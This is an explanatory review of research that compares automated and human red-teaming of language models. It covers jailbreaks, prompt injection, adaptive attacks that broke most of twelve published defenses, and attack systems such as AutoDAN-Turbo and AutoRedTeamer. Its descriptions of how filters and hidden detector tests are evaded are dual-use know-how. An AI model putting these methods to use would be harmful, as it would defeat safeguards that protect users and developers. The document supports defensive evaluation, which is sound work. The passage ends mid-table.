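# Whether automated attackers will match expert humans against strong AI defenses

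## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose so that its owner can fix the weak points before a hostile attacker finds them. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use both human red-teamers and automated attackers. Human red-teamers write an input, read the response and try to think of a better one. Automated attackers are programs, or other AI models, that search for inputs that defeat a defense without a person choosing each attempt. In late 2025, skilled people still broke protected models that automated attackers could not. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported automated attackers that found more than their human testers did. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, an OpenAI model.

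*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes opposite precedents from two older fields. In image recognition, researchers learned to alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and simple algorithms that needed little computation found such alterations far better than any person could. In computer security, attackers use plenty of tools, but new attacks still come mostly from human ingenuity, except where the job is a plain search such as guessing passwords. Researchers who turned to language models expected algorithms to do as well as they had on images, but their programs were slow and expensive to run, and expert humans routinely outdid them. Which precedent holds in the end matters because large-scale human testing is expensive. A program as good as the best people would let a developer test every release, but it would also let an attacker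 with money and no skill do what those experts can.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a publisher trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader who gets the murderer's name by disguising the question as another task has jailbroken the model. Developers worry about jailbreaks that get help with things like biological weapons or breaking into computers.

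A prompt injection is text that makes a model disobey the people entitled to instruct it, usually placed in material the model reads for a user. For example, an email might contain a line telling the assistant that summarizes a user's inbox to decline all of Friday's meetings. If the assistant declines them, the injection has worked. Wallace and colleagues call this kind indirect, and call an injection direct when a user overrides the developer's instructions in the chat. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described a public challenge to make an email agent reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed, but he still advised against deploying such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

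### The target

Attackers of commercial systems usually face a defended target, meaning a model together with its protections. Safety training teaches the model to refuse certain requests and to distrust instructions from outsiders. A classifier safeguard is a separate model that reads inputs, outputs or both and blocks any it flags as harmful. System design limits what a successful attack can do, for instance by requiring approval before an agent sends money. Batch-level monitoring checks many interactions from an account or group for misuse that might not be apparent in any single exchange.

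Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes such a layered target. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger on certain topics, a less capable model answers instead. This happens in under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for everyone, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted users. An attacker who gets through one configuration may not get through the other.

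Targets with the same brand name can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to attack. Anthropic tested prompt injection against models that browse the web, with external safeguards off, and measured a success rate of 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against its successor, Opus 5. Difficulty also varies with the setting in which a single model is used. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. We can't determine whether a program or a person is the better attacker by comparing the program's result on one of these targets with the person's result on another.

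Defenses can also make a system less useful, and a fair test has to report how much. Nasr and colleagues found that one prompt-injection detector cut the share of ordinary tasks an agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### Why the attacker has to adapt

Static attacks come from a fixed list, while an attacker revises adaptive attacks in response to the particular defense. Researchers reported success for many published defenses after testing them only against static attacks, which are easy to train against. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 such defenses and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the reported attack success rate for most had been near zero. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with the standard list to 96% with tuned attacks.

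Human attackers adapt without anyone telling them to. If the program they are compared with only replays a fixed list of attacks, a human win shows the value of adapting but very little about people in particular.

The human and automated attackers also need equal access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and internal calculations. Black-box access usually means seeing only the outputs, as a paying customer usually does, though some researchers also use the term when the attacker receives the model's probability scores.

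### Kinds of automated attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe nearly all attackers, including humans, as repeating a loop in which they propose an input, score the result, select the promising candidates and update their approach. Different kinds of attacker vary in how they propose inputs and in what they learn.

Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which small change to the text would push it toward the forbidden answer. They generally need white-box access, and they use many queries. The best-known one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to tune a string of 20 tokens, or word fragments. Nasr and colleagues still consider such methods unreliable on text.

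Search methods keep a pool of candidate attacks, alter the better ones and test the new versions. In Nasr and colleagues' version, one language model writes the alterations and another grades each result from 1 to 10. Each scenario has a query budget of 800, meaning the attacker may try inputs on the target up to 800 times.

Prompted models are ordinary language models instructed to act as red-teamers. They rewrite the attack after each refusal, but their weights don't change. Their budgets can be tiny. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a well-known method of this type with at most nine responses from the target per request. A strategy-learning attacker also keeps a memory of which approaches worked and reuses or combines them.

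Attack models trained by reinforcement learning carry what they learn into later attempts, because each success or failure changes their weights. OpenAI stated in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it uses this kind of automated red teaming on its browser agent. In a variant called self-play, a developer trains attacker and defenders against each other, so that each faces a steadily harder opponent.

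### Match whom?

"As good as humans" can mean as good as the average participant, the best individual or a whole crowd, and these standards differ widely. Open competitions attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so Nasr and colleagues warn that the average entrant is a misleadingly weak opponent. The best individual is closer to what a company gets when it hires an expert, though the top scorer among hundreds was probably lucky as well as skilled.

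A crowd has an advantage because it counts as successful if any member succeeds. If thirty people each have an independent one-in-ten chance of breaking a system, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them will. A program may therefore outperform most individuals and still do worse than the crowd. In the 2025 comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the crowd broke every scenario, the best individual broke 75%, and the search program broke 69%.

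### Success per what?

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios (sometimes "goals" or "behaviors") in which at least one attempt works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily the two get mixed up. An earlier study reported that its own jailbreak outperformed GCG by 89% to 31%, but it chose the best of 392 responses per request for its own jailbreak and used only one for GCG. A method that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

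The arithmetic behind that figure is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so

ASR after k attempts = 1 - (1 - p)^k.

Now let a person succeed on 5% of attempts and have the patience for 50, while a program succeeds on 1% and makes 800. Suppose further that a human attempt takes six minutes and costs $10, and a program's takes 15 seconds and costs $1. (All of these figures are invented for the example.)

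| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 5% | 1% |
| Attempts available | 50 | 800 |
| Success per scenario, full budget | 92% | 99.97% |
| Success per scenario, 50 attempts each | 92% | 39% |
| Average attempts to a first break, no limit | 20 | 100 |
| Average time to a first break | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| Average cost of a first break | $200 | $100 |

The person is five times better per attempt, but the program does better per scenario if it can use its whole budget of attempts. The program also takes less time. It is cheaper only if each attempt costs little. At $3 each, its 100 attempts would cost $300, which is more than the person costs.

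Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report such a reversal in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They compared two automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Repetition alone can also account for much of an attacker's success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised requests to an older open model 50 times each, with its randomness turned up, and got 83% of them answered. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, as measured by a slightly different judge. A program that beats people per scenario may therefore have succeeded through repeated attempts, without finding a clever attack.

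Developers have not agreed on a unit of measurement either. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Anthropic published prompt-injection rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 attempts on others, while OpenAI published a single score and Google published none.

Working time avoids some of this, because it doesn't depend on what counts as an attempt. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies used the hours the team needed to break a model. One model took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. He called the measure rough, and it is rougher for automated attackers, because their owner can run a hundred copies at once and finish sooner without improving the attack.

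### Any break, or a universal one

Davies spent seven hours on a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most or all forbidden requests in a domain. This is harder than getting one forbidden answer, and it matters because a harmful project usually needs many answers. If a trick works on 60% of requests, and a project needs ten different answers with one try at each, all ten come through only 0.6% of the time. More attempts help an attacker find some break, but one method is less likely to cover every question as the number of questions grows. Robustness also varies by category of harm. Davies's team needed around five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and around 10 minutes on other harmful categories.

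What counts as a "success" varies just as much. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attack on a defended model and counted it as successful on 67 of 100 forbidden behaviors. When they required operationally useful detail, the count fell to 24.

A person, or more often another model, has to judge whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate the request into a little-used language. Checking only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while using a model to grade how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. In many cases the target had only translated the request back into English. A careless judge probably favors programs over people, because a program that optimizes a score will exploit the score's flaws. Nasr and colleagues found that their trained attacker earned high scores just by repeating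 a string, and they checked their reported successes by hand.

### Why real searches level off

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Published success rates fall well short of its predictions. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred 63%. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, VentureBeat's figures rise from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the two-hundredth without safeguards (57.1% with them), while the formula predicts practically 100%.

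The main reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If the person with a 5% average succeeds 9.9% of the time in half the scenarios and 0.1% of the time in the other half, fifty attempts break nearly all of the easy half and about one in twenty of the hard half. That makes 52% overall instead of 92%. Even 800 attempts at the same rates would reach only 78%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern on real jailbreak data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Each request followed the formula, but a small group of very hard requests kept the overall success rate down.

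Feng and colleagues model the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts. If the chance that one attempt succeeds varies across requests according to a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1), that share shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(-α), where a low α means many very hard requests. With α at 0.4, about 40% of the requests still unbroken will remain so after ten times as many attempts. The exact curve is disputed. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted a power law to its results, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law.

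Uneven failure rates across behaviors also affect how defenses rank. Zhang and colleagues found that, on one model, a defense that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts failed on 12 of 100 behaviors when an attacker had a hundred tries at each. A classifier that stopped only 95.6% of attempts failed on 10, presumably because its failures were concentrated on the same few behaviors.

Attempts also repeat one another. Zhang and colleagues found that the hundred attempts in an early run were identical because they had set the target to answer without randomness, and they had to rerun the whole experiment. Less extreme repetition is common, because a search that has settled on one idea keeps producing variations of it. Nasr and colleagues' search program mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they suspected that parallel searches would help more than longer ones. A defender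 who monitors accounts can also end a search by closing the account long before attempt 800.

Learning from earlier attempts, by contrast, helps the attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave the same prompted attacker equal numbers of queries, either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could see earlier results, and the sequence broke more scenarios. Dependence between attempts therefore hurts an attacker when the attempts repeat each other but helps when they build on each other. As a result, nobody can work out a given attacker's success rate at its full budget from its single-attempt rate without running it to that budget.

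### Four yardsticks

A claim that programs match human experts can be put to four tests, and an attacker may well pass some and fail others.

1. Coverage: the share of scenarios broken on the same defended target, with the same access and a stated budget, set against both the best individual and the crowd.
2. Cost: the hours and money that go into a first break, including computing and the people who build and run the program.
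3. Breadth: whether the attacker finds universal jailbreaks that yield usable help, or only scattered single breaks.
4. Adaptation: whether it gets through a new or repaired defense without an expert redesigning it. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Nasr and colleagues, people chose how to score success against each defense and gave the attacker the methods section of the paper describing it. No person picked the individual attempts, but a fair amount of human expertise went in before the first one.

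## How large was the human lead in 2025?

In 2024 people seemed to be far ahead of automated attackers. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, commissioned experienced red-teamers to jailbreak a small open model under each of four defenses. Up to three people tried each forbidden request, with 30 minutes each. The red-teamers got harmful answers to more than 70% of 240 requests on three of the defenses, and to 51.7% on the fourth. Developers of such defenses had often reported attack success rates below 10%, but they had tested against automated attacks limited to one message.

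Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on three of the defenses, and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. The attacks broke 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% of requests, while people broke 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9%. The human lead therefore ranged from about 20 to 65 percentage points. However, over 90% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message, and the automated attacks were limited to one. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more, and Li and colleagues warned against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison.

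Researchers have since automated attacks that run over many messages. One of these programs may outperform another because it writes better messages or just because it has a larger search budget, according to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that tries to separate the two causes.

### Twelve defenses and what broke them

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave the programs a better chance. For each of 12 published defenses, they picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defense. They later published the study at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference.

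Some of the defenses add instructions to the model's prompt, such as by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on known attacks, or put a separate filter before or after it. Two rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel has a detector model repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails, the text has probably taken control of it. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions, the instructions for them must have come from the material it read.

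For defenses that work with any model, the search results below are from attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmarks differ, so the rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Defense | Type | Automated attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Added instructions | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
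| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 94% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden test | Search | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

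Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack only on RPO, where it had a 96% success rate. They did not test Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic trains to protect its models. The training-based defenses trained models on fixed or weak attacks, and what the models learned did not carry over to new attacks.

The reinforcement-learning attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts each for every task. It did badly against Data Sentinel at first, but midway through training it found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defense. It improved more gradually against other defenses.

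The result for Circuit Breakers casts doubt on the 2024 comparison. Against this defense, Li and colleagues measured success rates of 51.7% for people and 8.3% for six programs combined. A year later, a trained attacker reached 100% on requests from the same benchmark. It had the advantage of a description of the defense, which the six programs lacked, and of the model's probability scores, which the people lacked. Still, the 8.3% seems to have reflected weak attacks more than any limit on what a program could do.

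The search program had more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini than with most of the defenses. It broke at least 96% of scenarios on three other undefended models, but only 75% on GPT-5 Mini without a defense and 47% when Spotlighting protected it. Nasr and colleagues believe the program would break GPT-5 Mini too with a larger budget.

Search also succeeded more often when it was given details of the defense. Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, its success rate rose from 76% without that information to 95% with the defense's paper and implementation. Its attacks used disguises, unusual formats and different languages, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy.

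### The competition

Nasr and colleagues tested human attackers in an open online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections against simulated agents that handled workplace messages, email and travel, and watched each agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. The site automatically checked whether each attack had worked, and human judges settled appeals.

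A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. First place paid $8,000, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. The $200 prizes led many people to keep submitting after they had succeeded.

Participants broke every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defense. Unlike the participants, the search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt against a filter.

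Most human submissions failed, though. Against Spotlighting, success rates ranged from 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash to less than 1% on GPT-5 Mini, which also resisted the search program. On GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter, the rate rounds to zero. These rates may understate human success because the site also required the agent to finish the user's own task, a condition Nasr and colleagues dropped when they compared people with programs.

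The rates are also a poor guide to how good a defense is. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher rate with Spotlighting than without it (28.8%), and so did several other models with other defenses. This is probably because participants reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version, or kept shortening a successful attack to win the $200, and not because Spotlighting made the model weaker.

The success rate per attempt was also low in a much larger competition. In one month, participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections against agents running on 22 leading models (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). Only about 3% worked, but that still meant more than 60,000 attacks succeeded.

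### The 29 shared scenarios

Nasr and colleagues had results from both human attackers and automated search for 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a particular model. This was the closest thing to a fair comparison between people and a program in 2025.

| Attacker | Share of scenarios broken | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% | 29 |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% | 22 |
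| Search program, up to 800 queries each | 69% | 20 |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% | Fewer than 20 |

In late 2025, the crowd led the program by nine of the 29 scenarios, and the best individual led it by about two. If we treat the scenarios as a random sample, the margin of error on the program's success rate is around 17 percentage points, or about five scenarios, so the individual's lead could easily be luck.

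The individual result is also limited because only three people tried every scenario. The best of three is a much lower bar than the best of 500, and a stronger participant may have been left out of the comparison for skipping a few challenges. The three also put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the program had the same budget for each. Nasr and colleagues say they would trust the result more if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each scenario. These problems could have hidden a larger human lead, since a determined specialist might have broken well over 75%.

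The crowd's result probably exaggerates the human advantage. Up to a few hundred people attacked each scenario independently, while the program made a single search without restarting. The crowd's query limit also appears to apply to each participant separately. Nasr and colleagues describe people as using fewer queries, and report that the best participant needed as few as 50, but 200 people sending 50 queries each would send 10,000 in total, more than twelve times the program's limit.

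Restarting the search might have closed much of the gap. The program's searches usually leveled off by about the 200th query, so it could have split the same 800 queries among four separate searches. If each new search had a one-in-five chance of success on each of the nine scenarios where the program failed, three new searches per scenario would break about four of the nine. That would lift the program to 24 out of 29, or 83%, better than the best individual. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the program may have been unable to break some of the nine however often it restarted. But its results varied a lot from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues think it plausible that independent runs would have helped significantly.

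The comparison also left out the reinforcement-learning attacker, which was tested on four defenses while people and the search program attacked the other eight. Nine months later, Wallace and colleagues reported that their trained attacker had outperformed human-written prompt injections in the same environments.

### Why automation came out ahead on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, April 2025) seems to contradict all this. It reported a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. The researchers work at Dreadnode, a security company that runs Crucible, a free website where people practice attacking AI systems. In each challenge, the user tries to make a system reveal a hidden string called a flag. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

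These percentages are shares of user-challenge pairs, so a user who fails 500 times on a challenge and then solves it counts as one success. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. Only 347 pairs, about 5% of the total, involved any automation. Users relied on automation alone in 160 of those pairs and solved the challenge in 76.9% of them. In the other 187, users also worked by hand and solved the challenge in 63.1%. Mulla and colleagues counted both groups as automated.

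"Automation" here mostly means a script the user wrote to try variations of their own idea. In one challenge, a script failed 613 times before getting the flag, while a person would probably have given up after a few dozen attempts. In another, a user working by hand got the flag in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a game. The study therefore compares people who use tools with people who don't, and it doesn't measure how a program would do without a person supplying the ideas.

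Even as a test of tools, the comparison is imperfect, because users may have turned to scripts mainly on the harder challenges, a concern Mulla and colleagues raise. Their results for each challenge suggest that this hardly affects the overall rates. Manual users would still have succeeded about 47% of the time if they had faced the same mix of challenges as the users with scripts.

Persistence and skill are more likely explanations. Someone who lost interest after three messages counts as a manual failure, and 41% of all users never solved anything. People who write scripts are probably more determined and more knowledgeable about computer security.

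Scripts also made many more attempts per session than people did, although it isn't clear how many more. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. The 868 automated sessions would then have made about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset contains. If the manual average is right, the dataset's total leaves about 72 attempts per automated session, which is still nine times the manual average.

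The standard of comparison matters even more. The 47.6% describes the average manual user, whom Nasr and colleagues consider a misleadingly weak opponent. Collectively, Crucible users without scripts solved 28 of the 30 challenges at least once, only one fewer than users with scripts. About four people tried one of the remaining two challenges without a script, and about 17 tried the other, so manual users hardly had a chance to solve them.

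Crucible's challenges suit programs in some ways. The site confirms a correct flag immediately, so a script can stop as soon as it succeeds, and users can send requests from code using templates that Dreadnode provides. But a clear signal of success can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated agents in the 2025 competition also came with an automatic check, and the search program still trailed the crowd.

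The strength of the target probably matters more. Most Crucible challenges ran on models that were already old or small, such as GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. When a check reports only success or failure, a program can't tell which failed attempts came close, and as Nasr and colleagues point out, its search then becomes little better than random. Random variation can be enough against a weak model, where many different wordings work, but it is rarely enough when almost none do.

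The results on individual challenges fit this explanation, although the numbers are small. The solve rate was higher with automation on 25 of the 30 challenges. Automation barely helped on the hardest one, where users had to get an agent to run system commands. Users made more than 55,000 attempts on that challenge, and the solve rate was 6% with automation (one success among roughly 16 users) and 4% without.

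Dreadnode also tested language models that had to devise the attacks themselves. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave models 70 Crucible challenges, with the same instructions and starter code that human users receive. Each model could take up to 100 steps per run, and most had ten runs at each challenge. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs.

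The models often finished in minutes what had taken people hours or days. This probably overstates the difference in working time, because Mulla and colleagues calculated human times on Crucible from a user's first submission to the solution, including breaks. The models' success depended heavily on the kind of task. Leading models averaged 49% on prompt injection, but even the best stayed below 26% on challenges that required exploiting the surrounding computer system or reconstructing information stored inside a model.

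## Do reasoning and learned strategies make automated attackers stronger?

Automated attackers in 2025 tended to stop finding new approaches. The search program that Nasr and colleagues tested, for example, usually stopped improving long before its budget ran out. Some researchers have responded by giving the attacker a memory, so that it can reuse what worked on earlier requests. Others plan attacks over a whole conversation using reasoning models, which work through a problem in a hidden draft before they answer. More recently, researchers have had coding agents improve the attack algorithms.

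Reasoning and learned strategies have each raised automated attackers' success rates. But most of the targets in the studies below had no protection beyond their own safety training. None of the studies had people attack the same targets, so we can't tell from them how close the automated attackers came to matching expert humans.

### A library of strategies

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that starts with no jailbreak strategies and writes its own library of them. One language model writes jailbreaks, and another scores the target's replies for harmfulness. When an attempt scores higher than an earlier one, a third model compares the two, describes what changed and saves the description as a strategy. The attacker stores what it learns as text, unlike a trained attacker such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, which stores it in its weights.

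The system stores each strategy with the refusal it overcame. Suppose the publisher's model from the earlier example refuses to name the murderer in one novel because that would spoil the book, and the attacker finds a disguise that works. When the model refuses in similar words over another novel, the system looks up the old refusal and suggests the same kind of disguise. If the stored strategies have helped only a little in such cases, the attacker may combine them. If they have hardly helped at all, the system instructs the attacker to avoid them and try something else. The system needs only black-box access.

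The attacker practiced on 50 requests, then made five passes through HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, with up to 150 attempts per request in each pass. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and tested it on the same 400 requests. Reusing these requests could have inflated the results, but success fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets.

With Meta's Llama 3 70B as the attacker, the system succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests across eight targets. The best earlier method, which chooses among eight human-written strategies, succeeded on 33.1%. The system did best on GPT-4 Turbo, at 88.5%, but rarely succeeded against Anthropic's models of the time. A version with a smaller attacker succeeded on 3.0% of requests on Claude 2 and 1.6% on Claude 2.1. Making the requests without a jailbreak worked 2.0% of the time on each.

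The clearest sign that memory helped comes from a comparison at equal query budgets. PAIR and TAP are automated attackers that rewrite a prompt after each refusal but build no library. These are the shares of requests each system broke on Llama 3 70B:

| Queries per request | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| 15 | 24.7% | 16.5% | 14.7% |
| 25 | 46.0% | 21.5% | 24.4% |
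| 75 | 52.7% | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| 125 | 63.8% | 21.5% | 24.4% |

The three systems perform about equally at first. PAIR and TAP then stop improving by the 25th query, while AutoDAN-Turbo continues to improve. This is consistent with the library preventing the attacker from getting stuck, but the systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the library's contribution.

A finished library also saves queries. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 6.7 queries per successful jailbreak, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. But building the library took around 50,000 queries per target, so an attacker would need roughly 1,100 successful jailbreaks to save that many. Building one therefore suits a developer who tests every release better than someone who wants one answer. An attacker could also borrow a library instead, because strategies learned on one model also worked on others.

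Liu and colleagues also gave different attackers the same library of 21 strategies, which Llama 2 7B, a small and older model, had learned by attacking a copy of itself. Llama 3 70B, a more capable model, used these strategies more successfully than Llama 2 7B did. Switching the attacker from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 70B raised the success rate from 41.3% to 58.8% against Llama 3 70B, but only from 27.5% to 33.4% against Llama 2 7B.

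Human ideas still helped the attacker. Liu and colleagues gave it seven jailbreak strategies from academic papers, in one condition at the start and in another after it had apparently run out of its own ideas, having gone 3,000 attempts without finding a new strategy. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate rose from 88.5% to 90.2% with the early addition and to 93.4% with the late one. The late addition also increased the library from 56 strategies to 70. That gain of 14 was twice the number supplied, presumably because the attacker combined the new ideas with its own.

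### Searching the library harder

AutoDAN-Turbo writes only one prompt per round, so a good strategy may fail because it is poorly worded. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) kept the strategy library fixed and made the attacker search more before settling on a prompt. The best-of-N version writes several prompts from the same strategies, sends them all and keeps the one that scores highest. The beam-search version tries several strategies, keeps the most successful ones, adds another strategy to each and repeats. Liu and Xiao ran both versions on HarmBench.

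| Target | One prompt per round | Best of 8 | Beam search, width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.9% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 21.2% | 26.1% | 33.7% |

Despite the title, this experiment measures the value of search, not of reasoning ability, since the same reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the attacks in every condition.

The two kinds of search also sent different numbers of prompts. Under the published algorithm, a beam search of width 8 sends the target at least 72 prompts per round if it combines two or more strategies, while best-of-8 sends eight. The extra prompts may account for much of the beam search's lead. But a beam search of width 2, which can use as few as six prompts per round, succeeded on 26.8% of requests against o4-mini, slightly more than best-of-8. On the two Llama models, it barely improved on a single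 prompt. Combining strategies may therefore matter most against targets that resist each strategy separately, though o4-mini is the only such target in the experiment, and even the widest search failed on two-thirds of requests against o4-mini.

### Choosing attacks from memory

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) provides the best direct measurement of memory's effect on automated attacks. Its system keeps a toolbox of complete attack methods. One agent reads recent research papers, writes code for attacks that look promising and reworks any that succeed on fewer than 30% of trial requests. A second agent chooses methods for each new request, using a record of which methods and combinations worked on similar ones.

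To see what the record contributed, they ran the system on GPT-4o with and without it, and also with random choices.

| How the system chose attacks | Requests broken | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 69% | 16 |
| Without memory | 43% | 24 |
| At random | 12% | 20 |

Memory of past results added 26 percentage points and cut the number of queries by a third. The agent's own judgment helped even more, because without that memory the agent did 31 points better than chance. Both figures come from one model with no added defense.

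The system gained more from choosing and combining attacks well than from adding new ones. It started with four human-designed attacks, and the paper-reading agent added eight more, some from the literature and some its own. On Llama 3.1 70B, the system broke 75% of requests with the original four, 78% with only the agent's additions and 82% with all twelve. The best single combination it found paired two of the original attacks and broke 83% of requests, about as many as the full system, although neither attack broke more than 63% alone.

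Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much harder to break. AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 28% of requests, compared with 5% for TAP, 4% for PAIR and 2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. A single fixed prompt written by a well-known human jailbreaker succeeded on 14%, more than TAP, PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo, and AutoRedTeamer had that prompt in its toolbox from the start.

Zhou and colleagues also tested three added defenses on Llama 3.1 70B. The defenses reduced AutoRedTeamer's success rate from 82% to 74%, 54% and 39%. The most effective was RPO, one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues later attacked. PAIR's success rate fell much further against RPO, from 60% to 7%, so choosing among many attacks helped against a defense that stops most of them. Still, an automated attacker could do much better than 39%. Nasr and colleagues adapted their reinforcement-learning attacker to RPO, and it reached 98% in their tests.

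The only human baseline for AutoRedTeamer was a fixed set of prompts. On Llama 3 8B, for example, AutoRedTeamer's test cases succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for a human-curated benchmark. A person who could see the refusals and try again would presumably have done better than the benchmark.

### Models that persuade

A reasoning model may not need a library. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four such models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) a single set of instructions and had them try to talk other models into giving harmful answers. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine targets about 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and poison. The targets had only a standard one-line instruction to be helpful. Three models rated each reply from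 0 to 5, and only a 5, for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak. Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets.

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a reply with the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. An attacker that succeeded only 10% of the time in each of 36 independent pairings would score 98% by this measure. Individual replies received the top score much less often, ranging from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

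The rates for individual targets are more informative, although they still count a request as broken if any of the four attackers succeeded. For seven of the nine targets, they were:

| Target | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
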